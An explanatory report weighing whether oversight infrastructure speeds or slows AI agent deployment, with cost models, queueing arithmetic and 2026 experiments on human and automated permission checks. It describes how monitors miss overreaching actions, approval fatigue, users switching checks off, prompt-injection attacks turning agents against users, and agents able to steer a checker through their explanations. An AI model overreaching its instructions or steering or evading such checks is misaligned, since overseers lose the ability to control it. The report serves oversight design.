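# Does oversight speed up or slow down the deployment of autonomous AI? The arguments and the evidence

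## What oversight infrastructure is, and what "faster" means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or changing records, to achieve a goal someone gave it. For example, a system that rewrites the faulty part of a billing program and puts the new version into use is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the fault is not. Organisations that deploy agents have to decide how closely to watch them and which steps need someone's approval first. Oversight infrastructure is the set of tools and procedures an organisation uses to see, check, stop and answer for what its agents do.

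People disagree about whether this infrastructure speeds up or slows down work. Some argue that each approval adds delay, and that enough approvals cancel the advantage of using an agent. Others argue that close monitoring saves more time than it takes because it prevents failures, which take time to repair and can lead to long restrictions. Part of the disagreement is over definitions. "Oversight" includes some measures that make an agent wait and others that don't, and "faster" can mean at least three things.

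### One billing fix, start to finish

Suppose a subscription company charges customers twice when they switch plans mid-month, and an engineer asks an agent to find and fix the fault.

Before the agent does anything, the company should have a named owner for it, meaning a person who answers for what it does. Here, the owner is the engineer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a commercial reason to name one, since outsiders may avoid dealing with a company's agents if nobody can answer for them.

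An activity log records each step the agent takes, such as reading the billing code, searching old invoices or running tests, so that someone can read it later. Live monitoring checks those actions against a set of rules as they happen and raises a flag if, for example, the agent starts copying card numbers into a file outside the project. A company can have either without the other. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) notes that a monitor need not store anything, which matters to business customers who don't want a supplier keeping their data. But a monitor can flag only what it can recognise on the spot, so it suits clear rules. Slow or scattered harms show up in the logs, if at all.

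Next the agent tries to run a script that alters a shared test database. An automated check, a program that works with no person involved, decides whether the action may proceed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent can read files, and edit files inside the project, without the check. A second AI model reviews most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a yes or no, then reasons at length only about the actions it flagged. After a refusal, the agent gets the reason and looks for another approach. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, it has to stop and ask the user. OpenAI has built a similar check for its coding agent, Codex, also using a separate model call.

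An automated check can make two kinds of error. A false positive blocks a harmless action, which causes delay, and a false negative lets a harmful action through. Anthropic measured a false positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own staff. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the false negative rate was 17%, or about nine actions, which is too few for a precise estimate. The first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones, so the second pass removed most of the unnecessary blocks but let more harmful actions through. Whoever tunes a check of this kind has to trade one type of error against the other.

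The agent finishes its fix and opens a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before it joins the main program. A second engineer reads it and either approves it or sends it back. This human approval step and the automated check are both checkpoints, points where work stops until a person or a program approves it.

After approval, the company deploys the new version through a staged release, giving it to 1% of customers, then to 10%, and counting double charges at each stage before going further. At 10%, customers on annual plans start receiving refunds they are not owed. The team performs a rollback, which restores the previous version of the program within minutes but does not recover the refunds already paid. Chan and colleagues concede in the 2025 paper that some actions are practically impossible to undo. They also warn that easy reversal creates moral hazard, because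 it gives developers less reason to build good checks and users less reason to watch.

Some weeks later, an auditor who had no part in the work uses the log to reconstruct which instruction, approval and release led to the wrong refunds. The owner is accountable for the result.

### What waits and what doesn't

Of these mechanisms, only the checkpoints make the agent wait. The log, the live monitor and the audit run alongside the work or after it. A staged release delays the fix for most customers, but the first 1% get it at once. A rollback takes no time unless something fails. Approvals can therefore slow agents down at the same company where monitoring speeds them up.

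OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper on how to run agents safely, makes this distinction explicitly. It recommends giving users a ledger of the agent's actions, which it calls "lighter-touch" than approval because people can see a wider range of actions without substantially slowing the system. As a condition, actions that people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. In the billing example, code edits could simply be logged, while refunds should wait for a person's approval.

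Later practice has mostly followed that division. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that in the company's own use of the agent, everyday low-risk actions should meet no friction and higher-risk ones should stop for review. Under the Singaporean government's framework, as MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* summarises it, organisations should define the "significant checkpoints" at which a human must approve. Neither document requires approval for every action, and the main question for most organisations is where to put the checkpoints.

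Monitoring can also make work wait, however. In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues allow a monitor to block behaviour as well as flag it, and they suggest pausing a flagged activity until the user confirms it, much as a bank freezes an account when it suspects fraud. Such a monitor is a checkpoint for whatever it flags, and how much it delays work depends on its false positives. Even when nothing waits for it, monitoring takes computing, and it takes labour because somebody has to read the flags.

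A checkpoint can also stop providing protection while still causing delay. One cause is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests pile up. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer present does not make oversight reliable, partly because the person supervising an agent is usually its user too. That person has to do their own task while judging each of the agent's steps and anticipating its consequences. If the second engineer in the billing example approves forty pull requests a day after a glance at each, the reviews still delay the work but add little protection, an arrangement neither side of the dispute would defend.

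### Three speeds

The simplest meaning of "faster" is a shorter time to first release, measured from the instruction to a live change. Removing a checkpoint will nearly always shorten this time. A manager planning a year's work cares more about the sustained rate of reliable changes, which is the number per month that go live and stay live without repair. A third meaning is a shorter time until people trust an agent with more autonomy, for instance by letting it release billing changes without a second engineer.

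These can move in opposite directions. A company that skips review might have the billing fix live on the first afternoon, but then spend two weeks recovering refunds and keep agents out of the billing system for the rest of the year. Conversely, a company that reviews every change for two years, but never uses the record to relax any restrictions, may release reliably while its agents gain no autonomy.

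Software engineering already has widely used measures for the first two speeds. They come from DORA, a research programme that since 2014 has studied how software teams deliver their work. DORA started with four variables, according to *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026), and their names and definitions have changed since. The current set has five measures, three of which matter most here.

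Lead time, as Harvey defines it in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, runs from when someone commits a change to version control, the system that stores successive versions of the code, to when the change is live. It therefore includes the wait for a colleague to read a committed pull request, but not the delay from automated checks that hold an agent up while it is still writing. A company could double the number of those checks and see no difference in this measure.

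The change failure rate is the share of changes that cause a fault needing repair or reversal. Rework is the time people spend repairing, reversing or rebuilding something already released. DORA's closest measure of rework is the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of an incident. It counts deployments rather than hours, so ten minutes spent restoring an old version and two weeks spent recovering refunds could each count as one unplanned deployment.

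DORA also measures how long a team takes to recover from a failed deployment. This is easy to confuse with trust recovery, the period after a failure in which people pause or restrict a system until they are willing to rely on it again. In the example, the billing system recovers within minutes of the rollback, but trust recovery for the agent takes the rest of the year. None of the five DORA measures captures trust recovery, which is a problem for the argument that oversight saves time because that argument depends heavily on how long these restrictions last.

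### The proposals, and how far agents already act alone

Much of this subject's vocabulary comes from the two papers by Chan and colleagues, although neither was written to answer a question about speed. The 2024 paper raises a governance concern that, as people delegate more to agents, nobody may know where, why, how and by whom agents are being used. It calls this information "visibility" and proposes three ways to get more of it: identifiers that show when an agent is taking part in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. The paper does not recommend adopting these measures immediately, because records of what an agent did can amount to records of what its user did, and governments or companies could abuse them.

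The 2025 paper has a broader subject, agent infrastructure, meaning the technical systems and shared protocols outside an agent that shape how it interacts with the world. Some of these trace actions to an agent or a person, some govern how agents interact with others, and some detect and repair harm. They include systems that a single company fixing its bills would hardly need, such as ways for agents to make binding commitments to each other. The part closest to everyday oversight is the "oversight layer", which combines a monitor that detects when someone should step in with an interface for doing so.

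Chan and colleagues argue that tying an agent's actions to a user could speed up adoption by making people more willing to use agents. They compare this with HTTPS, which made large-scale online shopping possible by securing web traffic. The analogy is plausible, but they offer no measurements of adoption with and without such accountability.

Meanwhile, people who use agents have been moving away from step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined records of Claude Code, which at the time asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with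 5% for new users. Most likely, experienced users replace step-by-step approval with monitoring.

The same study sampled almost a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because an AI model classified the actions from partial information.

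By August 2026 the automated check was replacing the human one by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. By then users were approving 97% of the requests they saw, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would surely include a change to billing. Coding is probably ahead of other work here, but Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of managers at large companies said their AI can act without routine review.

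### Which evidence can show cause

Harvey reports that speed and stability go together for most teams, with the best performers doing well on all five DORA measures and the worst doing badly. This correlation has at least three possible explanations. Careful practice may make teams fast. Teams that are already fast and reliable may have time to spare for careful practice. Or a third factor may produce both speed and stability. One candidate is the size of each change, which Harvey recommends keeping as small as possible because small changes are easier to move through the process and easier to recover from. Adding oversight would speed up a slow team only if the first explanation is correct.

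Randomized experiments are the best way to distinguish between such explanations. An ideal one would take a few thousand agent tasks, randomly send half of them through human approval, and count the reliable changes some months later. Real experiments tend to be narrower. Anthropic's controlled study with 1,053 paid testers planted one dangerous command in each session and recorded whether the tester approved it. This provides direct evidence about how well people check, but little evidence about how much work gets done.

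The next kind of evidence is a comparison around a rule change. If one company drops an approval step on a known date and a similar company keeps it, the difference in how their records change afterwards is fair evidence of the step's effect, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

Plain usage records rank lower, even when they cover millions of sessions. They show what people did under settings they chose themselves, so a difference between groups may be a selection effect, meaning that it comes from who joined each group. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of the automated check ship about 25% more pull requests than others, and credits the reduced interruption. That may be right, but the busiest developers may also have been the first to switch the check on, and more data of this kind can't distinguish between the two explanations. Pull requests are also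 only proposed changes, and some of them will fail.

Surveys are even weaker evidence of cause, because the same person usually reports both the oversight and the results, often from memory. Case reports are the weakest, because the press covers failures far more often than uneventful deployments and because nobody can observe how the same company would have fared with different controls. But they can show in detail how a failure led to a long restriction, which no survey can do.

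Evidence from older fields, such as aviation or ordinary software operations, falls at different points on the scale. Some of it is much stronger than any evidence so far on AI agents. But applying it to AI agents requires an extra step of argument, because a checklist that helps a surgical team may do nothing for an engineer facing several hundred approval requests a day.

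## The two arguments and the arithmetic behind them

Both sides accept that checking an agent's work takes time and that cleaning up after a failure takes more. They disagree about how these delays add up over months of work. Proponents of the friction argument think an approval delays work by much more than the minutes a reviewer spends on it. Those who make the savings argument think this is true of failures, which they expect to set a team back by much more than the hours it spends on repairs.

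### The friction argument

The argument starts with labour, because somebody has to read each change, and they don't read faster when an agent writes faster. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) argues that however good the AI is, a task can't take less time than a person spends specifying it, waiting for the result and checking it. OpenAI announced that leading models could do the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo calculates that if a person reviews every output, the review time alone limits GPT-5's speed gain to 3.6 times.

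Review also adds waiting time. A company can in an afternoon double the number of agents it runs, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the company's capacity to review doesn't grow with them. Finished changes pile up, and each one waits for those ahead of it.

When every approval takes days, teams bundle changes together and ask less often. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* argues that these larger, rarer releases do more damage when they go wrong. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a fault, a release of ten has an 18% chance of containing at least one. Ten separate releases would contain as many faults on average, but when the changes are bundled, the team has to search all ten to find the bad one, and a rollback withdraws the sound changes too. Managers often respond to such a failure by requiring more approvals, which lengthens the delay and enlarges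 the next batch, a pattern DORA calls a "vicious cycle".

Finally, slow approval leads people to bypass the process. Anthropic describes users of its coding agent escaping repeated prompts with a setting that turns them all off. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) derives similar behaviour from a formal model, in which workers who are short of time and poor at checking hand work to an AI without checking it at all. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends the point to whole markets, arguing that automation is getting cheaper faster than human verification, which gives firms a growing incentive to deploy unverified work instead of waiting for a check. If that is right, a strict approval rule can produce less oversight than a lenient rule that people follow.

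The friction argument is mainly against making work wait for an approver outside the team. DORA instead recommends review by a colleague during development, supported by automated tests and monitoring, so someone who makes the friction argument can still want substantial oversight infrastructure.

### The savings argument

The savings argument begins with how an agent's errors multiply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) compares a clerk with a purchasing agent. A clerk who misreads a supplier's page places one bad order, but an agent that misreads it keeps placing bad orders, forty in the paper's example, until somebody corrects the page or stops the agent. Earlier detection leaves less to repair, so a monitor that flagged the third order would leave only three to cancel.

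Repairs also delay other work. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that handles tasks either by hand or by reviewing AI drafts. Any errors the team misses come back to it for repair. In the paper's example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI it takes half an hour of review, but 15% of tasks return later for more than two hours of repair, so the average is 51 minutes. Using AI therefore takes less labour, but it can make waits longer because an occasional long repair delays everything behind it. If a new task arrives every two hours on average, the paper's formula gives a wait of about 42 minutes with AI and 33 by hand. AI shortens the wait only when tasks arrive faster than about 0.76 an hour, when the manual team is close to overload. Catching more errors before release would remove many of the long repairs.

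The forty bad orders could have come from the supplier's page, the search that retrieved it, the model that followed it, the permission that let the agent order, or the review schedule that let the error repeat. A log of each step shortens the diagnosis because the team can look up what happened instead of investigating every possibility. Darapaneni and colleagues value such records mostly because nobody can assign liability without them, but engineers need the same information to prevent more bad orders.

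The last step is that evidence of good behaviour lets an organisation loosen its checks. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reports that many agent systems never leave the experimental phase because risk assessors won't authorise behaviour they can't characterise. The length of the approval queue doesn't matter for such a system, because it has no release date. Reid and colleagues suggest judging an agent somewhat like an apprentice, by evidence that builds up over time, though they note that the comparison is imperfect because nobody can hold an agent accountable as they would an employee.

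Manufacturing has had a formal version of this for decades. Brown and Rutemiller describe the rules for changing the level of inspection in MIL-STD-105D, a US military standard for inspecting samples of purchased goods. After ten accepted lots in a row with few enough defects, the buyer could switch to a much smaller sample. If two of five consecutive lots were rejected, inspection became tighter until five lots in a row were accepted. A supplier knew in advance how to earn lighter checks and how long a restriction would last. A company that wrote such a rule for its agents would decide before a failure how long regaining trust should take, instead of arguing about it afterwards.

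### One five-minute review

Suppose 2% of an agent's changes fail and each failure takes up 600 minutes of people's time. The expected loss per change is 0.02 × 600, or 12 minutes. If a reviewer spends five minutes on every change and catches a share *s* of the failures, the review saves an average of 12*s* minutes per change. It therefore saves more time than it takes only if *s* is greater than 5/12, or about 42%.

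Reviewing 1,000 changes takes a company about 83 hours. If 20 of those changes would fail, a reviewer who catches 80% of them stops 16 failures and saves 160 hours, which leaves the company 77 hours ahead. A reviewer who follows the same procedure but catches only 15% stops three failures and saves 30 hours, which leaves it 53 hours behind. Both catch rates are plausible, since Anthropic found in its controlled study that human testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and its automated check caught 89%.

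*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) states the rule in general form. Let *q* be the chance that an item is correct, *L* the loss from an error, *c* the cost of review, and *r* the chance that an error remains after review. Review is worthwhile only if

*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*.

In the example, *q* is 0.98 and *c*/*L* is 0.0083, so review has to cut the failure rate from 2% to below 1.17%, which is the same 42% reduction. A company therefore can't use a single confidence level to decide when to review, because the right level changes with the cost of an error even if the agent and the reviewer stay the same.

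The table gives the minutes saved or lost per change when one assumption changes and the others stay as they were.

| Change to the example | Reviewer catches 80% | Reviewer catches 15% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | +4.6 | −3.2 |
| A failure costs 60 minutes because a rollback repairs it | −4.0 | −4.8 |
| A failure costs 6,000 minutes because nobody can undo it | +91 | +13 |
| Only 1% of changes fail | −0.2 | −4.1 |
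| Review takes one minute | +8.6 | +0.8 |

The loss from a failure matters most here, and it depends heavily on how easily the change can be reversed. When rollback is quick, even the careful reviewer wastes time. When nobody can undo the damage, even the inattentive reviewer is worth having, though the careful one would save another 78 minutes per change. Some of the dispute about oversight probably comes from people picturing different rows of this table. An engineer thinking of web pages and a finance director thinking of refunds can reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

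### The queue in front of the reviewer

So far the review costs only the time the reviewer spends on it. The change also has to wait for its turn. In the simplest model of a queue, one reviewer handles requests that arrive at random, and the reviews vary randomly in length. The average time a request spends in the system, including its own review, is

1 / (capacity − arrivals),

with both rates per hour. A reviewer who can clear 10 changes an hour and receives 8 keeps each change for 1/2 an hour, or 30 minutes. If arrivals rise to 9.5, the figure is 1/0.5, which is two hours. A 19% increase in work quadruples the delay, although the reviewer is no slower and was never idle for more than a fifth of the time.

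The delay grows so sharply because changes arrive at random. If one arrived exactly every six and a half minutes and each review took six minutes, none would wait. Instead, several sometimes arrive close together, and a reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has little spare time to clear the backlog. If changes arrive as fast as the reviewer can handle them, the average delay grows without limit.

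The agent can work on something else during these two hours of waiting, so they can't simply be added to the 12 minutes of labour. The careful reviewer saves 4.6 minutes of labour per change. At 8 arrivals an hour, that saving outweighs the delay if each hour of waiting loses the company less than about nine minutes' worth of work. At 9.5 arrivals, the limit is just over two minutes. The loss from delaying an urgent fix would easily exceed that limit, but the loss from delaying a tidier settings page would not.

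The same formula also gives some support to opponents of the friction argument, because a small improvement shortens delays a lot when a reviewer is near capacity. If the reviewer facing 9.5 arrivals an hour could clear 11 instead of 10, the average delay would fall from two hours to 40 minutes. Sending the reviewer fewer changes works even better. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested how much of an AI tool's output people have to check in document work such as extracting fund terms. When the tool gave only answers, a reviewer had to check all of them because there was no basis for choosing which to skip. When it also had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share to be checked fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Halving the 9.5 arrivals in this way would cut the average delay from two hours to about 11 minutes.

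That result comes from a small test that relied heavily on synthetic documents, which were cleaner than real ones. When the tools summarised real company filings, their stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. An organisation that used such scores to skip half its reviews would shorten its review queue without knowing what errors it had let through.

### Deming's rule, and when to depart from it

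If reviewing some changes is worth the cost, a company still has to decide how many to review. The statistician W. Edwards Deming answered this question for factories in his book *Out of the Crisis*, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains his answer. Let *p* be the share of incoming parts that are defective, *k*₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and *k*₂ the cost of repairing the final product if a defective part gets into it. The cheapest policy is to inspect nothing when *p* is below *k*₁/*k*₂ and everything when *p* is above it.

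One of Deming's examples is a television maker that paid $0.30 to test each circuit and $30 to repair a set containing a bad one. The break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, but the company tested every one, at a needless cost of $17.76 per television. In a department store, by contrast, a check cost $0.25, a mistake cost $500 to correct later, and one transaction in a thousand contained a mistake. That is twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked every transaction.

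The rule is to check either all the parts or none, because the parts are indistinguishable, so if checking one saves money on average, checking the next saves the same amount. For the agent's changes, *k*₁/*k*₂ is 5/600, or 0.83%. The 2% failure rate is higher, so the company should review every change.

But Deming assumed that inspection finds every defective part and that a final test catches any defect nobody inspected for. If a reviewer catches 15% of failures, the break-even failure rate rises from 0.83% to 5.6%, and under the rule there should then be no review. Deming also assumed a stable process. Papadakis, a supervisor of inspection technology who checked the rule against several manufacturing cases, stresses that it holds only while continuous monitoring shows that the process is under control. That condition is hard for an agent to meet, since its supplier may replace the underlying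 model. A failure rate measured last month may not apply after the change, so monitoring is necessary to skip inspection safely.

Papadakis also found a reason to doubt that checks will loosen with time. Deming aimed to improve the process until full inspection could stop, but in several of the cases inspection had to continue indefinitely.

Lijo works out how much evidence a company would need before it could stop checking an agent's drafts. In Lijo's model, a defect takes a person five minutes to find on average and ten more to repair, but 600 to deal with if it escapes. Checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate is below about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that an agent is below that rate, a company must audit 352 drafts in a row without finding a defect. At five minutes each, this takes about 29 hours, which seems manageable. But an agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, comfortably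 below the threshold, would still fail the test 83% of the time, because a single defect among the 352 drafts means failure.

Audits by a poor reviewer can make an unreliable agent look reliable. An agent that fails 2% of the time has less than one chance in a thousand of producing 352 good drafts in a row. If the auditor notices only 15% of defects, the agent has about one chance in three of appearing to have done so. The final step of the savings argument therefore depends on the catch rate as much as the first step does, and a long record of approvals is weak evidence of an agent's reliability unless someone has measured how many defects the reviewers catch.

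If an agent still needs checking, Lijo's formula also gives the best length for each check. At a 2% error rate, this is about 4.3 minutes, which would catch 58% of defects. As the agent improves, the person should spend less time checking, so the work gets faster, but the share of drafts that go out with an undetected defect stays at 0.85% until checking stops altogether. Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers rather than people, and found that they checked nearly everything or nearly nothing, switching close to the break-even point.

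Unlike with circuits, people can often tell which of an agent's changes are risky. Suppose that of every 100 changes, 20 touch the billing tables and fail 8% of the time, while the other 80 fail 0.5% of the time. The overall failure rate is still 2%. For the careful reviewer, checking all 100 saves 460 minutes, but checking only the 20 billing changes saves 668, because reviewing the other 80 takes more time than it saves. Checking only the billing changes also cuts the review queue by four fifths. Even the reviewer who catches 15% of failures now saves slightly more time than the reviews take.

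Recent work on allocating review follows this reasoning. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that, with capacity to review a fixed number of cases, the way to minimize expected loss is to choose the cases where review reduces it most, and to stop early if reviewing more cases would not reduce it further. The calculation includes the reviewer's misses and false alarms. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) similarly recommends concentrating reviewers where they improve quality most, since time used to review a reliable module is unavailable for a fragile one. Both approaches require someone to be able to estimate the risk before the review.

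### How much to leave unreviewed

Darapaneni and colleagues reach a middle course by another route, which applies even when all the actions look alike. Let *a* be the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, *c*ᵣ the cost of reviewing one action, and *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action. Let *β* measure how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. The average cost per action is

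*T*(*a*) = *c*ᵣ(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

The left-hand term is the cost of reviewing, which falls as the agent gets more freedom. The right-hand term is the harm, which rises faster and faster, because an error does more damage when the actions that build on it also go unreviewed. With *β* at zero there is no spread, and the answer is all or nothing, as with Deming. With spread, the cheapest unreviewed share is

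*a*\* = (*c*ᵣ − *h*) / (2*βh*),

provided that this falls between 0 and 1. If *h* is 0.3 times the review cost and *β* is 1.5, then *a*\* is 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, so people should review a little over a fifth of the actions. The book describes the harm in this case as a third of the review cost, but exactly a third would give 0.67. If *h* is 0.8 times the review cost, the share drops to 0.08. Once the harm is greater than the review cost, the agent should do nothing unreviewed.

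Putting an agent in the wrong risk class is a much bigger mistake than choosing a slightly wrong share of actions to review within the class. If a review takes five minutes and the expected harm is 1.5, reviewing everything loses 5 minutes per action, the optimum loses 3.64, and reviewing nothing loses 3.75. A company that dropped review entirely would lose only 3% more than at the optimum, while one that reviewed everything would lose 37% more. For the agent with harm at 0.8 of the review time, full review is within 1% of the best result, and no review doubles the loss.

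The model also assumes that a reviewed action does no harm. If reviewers catch only a share *s* of failures, the condition for allowing some autonomy changes from *h* < *c*ᵣ to *sh* < *c*ᵣ. In the running example, *h* is 12 and *c*ᵣ is 5, so under the original condition every change should be reviewed. If the reviewer catches only 15% of failures, *sh* is 1.8, and at least some changes should go through without review. This is because the review catches too few failures to justify reviewing every change, not because the agent is safer.

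Two limits override the calculation. Where the law requires human involvement, as the EU's data protection law does for certain decisions with legal effects on a person, Darapaneni and colleagues set *a* to zero. A shortage of reviewers may also force *a* above the optimum. Darapaneni and colleagues also cite a result from the economics of security that, under broad assumptions, the best level of spending on protection never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. For an expected loss of 12 minutes, that limit is 4.4 minutes, which is consistent with Lijo's figure of 4.3 and suggests that the five-minute review is slightly too long.

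The main weakness, which they acknowledge, is that nobody has estimated *h* or *β* for a real deployment. The formula shows which quantities a company should measure, but a company can't yet use it to choose a share of reviews for any particular agent.

### When more review catches less

Everything above treats the catch rate as fixed. Reid and colleagues use "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can follow. Reviewers come to trust the output too readily, develop approval fatigue, and may eventually lose the skills needed to spot an error. Approvals keep arriving on time, so saturation can set in long before any visible failure.

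Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the effect using 125 actions by a coding agent, chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a set number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 42% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw 64% of all actions, and 57% got through when the reviewer saw every action. Both figures are high because the automated filter was weak on such hard cases. Turan says the pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The simulation shows that more review can reduce safety if reviewers' attention declines roughly as assumed.

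Reviewers may check less even when they aren't tired. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers never tire, but each minute of checking delays everything else in the queue. As the queue grows, each minute delays more work, so a sensible reviewer lets more drafts through unread. In one of their illustrations, as risky drafts become more common, the level of risk at which a reviewer checks a draft rises from about 11% to 33%, so scrutiny falls when there is more to find. Shorter shifts might help a tired reviewer, but they wouldn't help one who skips checks to keep the queue moving.

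In the five-minute example, saturation moves a reviewer from the 80% column of the table towards the 15% column. A company should stop adding reviews well before the average catch rate falls to 42%, because each new request also takes attention from the others. Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's load, letting automated rules handle low-risk reversible actions, and planting known errors among the requests to measure how many of them reviewers catch. When requests exceed the cap, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or hire more reviewers. Each of these takes time or money, so protecting the quality of review brings back some of the delay described in the friction argument.

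### What the arithmetic leaves out

The five-minute example assumes that reviewers are interchangeable and errors are independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* lists differences between reviewers and correlated errors among the things its own rule may need to account for, along with queueing delay and errors that the review itself introduces. Correlated errors are a particular problem for automated checks. If an AI checker shares the blind spots of the agent it checks, its catch rate will be lowest on the failures the agent is most likely to produce, and a test on other failures will overstate the checker's value.

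Averages also hide rare disasters. A 2% chance of losing 600 minutes has the same expected loss as a one in 50,000 chance of losing 600,000 minutes, but a small company might survive the frequent small losses and not the rare large one. The person who saves the time is also often not the person who deals with the failure. In Lijo's model, when an agent is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time and a worker believes its error rate is a tenth of what it is, the worker finishes each task about 12 minutes sooner, so a manager who looks only at completion times would reward that worker. But the total time, including later repairs by other people, rises by 33.5 minutes.

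The most important omission for the savings argument is trust recovery, the weeks in which a company restricts an agent after a failure. None of these models has a separate term for it. If one failure in ten leads to a suspension that loses two working weeks (4,800 minutes), the average time lost per failure rises from 600 minutes to 1,080, and the catch rate at which the five-minute review breaks even falls from 42% to 23%. A reviewer who catches 15% of failures would still take more time than they save unless suspensions followed more than about 22% of failures.

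## Experiments on people and programs that check AI agents

Whether a review saves time depends largely on the share of failures it catches. In 2026 several research teams measured that share by giving people or programs a known mixture of good and bad actions and counting the bad ones they missed. People caught from 14% to 76% of the bad actions, depending mostly on what they could see and probably also on how often bad actions came up.

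### One dangerous command per session

The largest of these experiments is the study Anthropic published in August 2026, with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

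Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that they refused.

By these counts, a tester would have added little to the check. The check missed 116 commands, and testers caught six of those, about 5%. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, and a person would have had to decide on every prompt.

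Early in a session, testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they caught about 5%, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. This is probably the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in people overseeing an agent. However, testers who get through that many prompts may be the ones who read least, so selection could explain part of the drop.

The experiment has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product, on commands that should be easy for such a check. The testers may have been careless because none of their own code was at risk, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, and a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%. Finally, the experiment didn't measure time saved.

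### Errors per 1,000 actions

The check has two passes. The first is told to err towards blocking, and the second reconsiders whatever the first flagged. Both passes receive only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't use them to steer the check towards a bad decision.

The error rates from March 2026 mean 4 wrongly blocked actions per 1,000 harmless ones. The first pass alone would have blocked 85. Most of these blocks don't interrupt the user, who has to step in only after three in a row or twenty in a session. At 4 per 1,000, it would take about 5,000 harmless actions to reach twenty false blocks, compared with about 235 with the first pass alone. Manual approval, by contrast, interrupts the user for every action that needs permission.

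The 17% miss rate is a share of overreaching actions, so the number missed per 1,000 actions depends on how often agents overreach. If one action in 1,000 were an overreach, about five in every six blocks would be false alarms, even though the check would stop 83% of overreaches. Someone who saw only the blocked actions might conclude that the check was mostly a nuisance.

The check's miss rates of 17% in March and 11% in August don't show that it improved, because the two tests used different kinds of actions. The March figure comes from 52 real actions, taken from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. In most of the March misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but mistaken something the user said for permission. The August commands, by contrast, were planted and plainly dangerous. The testers' miss rate of 86%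 can't be compared with the 17% for the same reason. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action.

A third set of figures concerns attacks that use hidden instructions to turn an agent against its user. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 such scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the check on, but the average success rate was only 0.09% with all permission checks off, so the check could make little difference. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded 19% of the time without Codex's check and 5.8% with it. The value of a check therefore depends on the agent it guards, and a company that upgrades its agent may benefit less from the same check.

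### When nobody has said what is allowed

An outside test with vaguer requests gave much worse results. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine operations work, such as cancelling old computing jobs, and left unclear exactly what the agent was allowed to touch. Claude Code in its automatic mode let through 81% of the overreaching actions. Ji and colleagues say this figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17% because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

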